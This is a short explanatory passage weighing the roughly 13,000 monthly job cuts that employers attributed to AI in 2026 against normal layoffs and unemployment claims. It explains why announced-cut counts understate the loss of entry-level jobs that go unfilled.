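The cuts attributed to AI are also small compared with normal turnover. Employers attributed an average of about 13,000 cuts a month to AI in 2026. In September they laid off roughly 1.6 million people, about 1 per cent of their staff. Even if every attributed cut was real and took effect at once, AI would account for less than 1 per cent of layoffs. In a single week shortly before December, 181,000 people made new claims for unemployment benefit, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). That was the lowest number since 1969, but still more than all the cuts employers had attributed to AI in 11 months.

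The average of 13,000 a month is close to Goldman Sachs' estimate that AI was removing a net 16,000 jobs a month, but the two figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other. Goldman subtracted jobs gained from jobs lost, and its losses included jobs that employers never filled. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts only announced cuts, so it can miss cuts at small employers.

The count is especially poor evidence about the entry-level jobs Altman discussed in Sydney. It sorts cuts by industry, place and reason, but not by the age or seniority of the people affected. It also leaves out jobs that companies stop filling, which appear to account for most of the decline in young workers' employment. If a bank blamed AI for dismissing 50 experienced programmers, and also cancelled its graduate programme and hired 500 fewer people, the total would rise by only 50.
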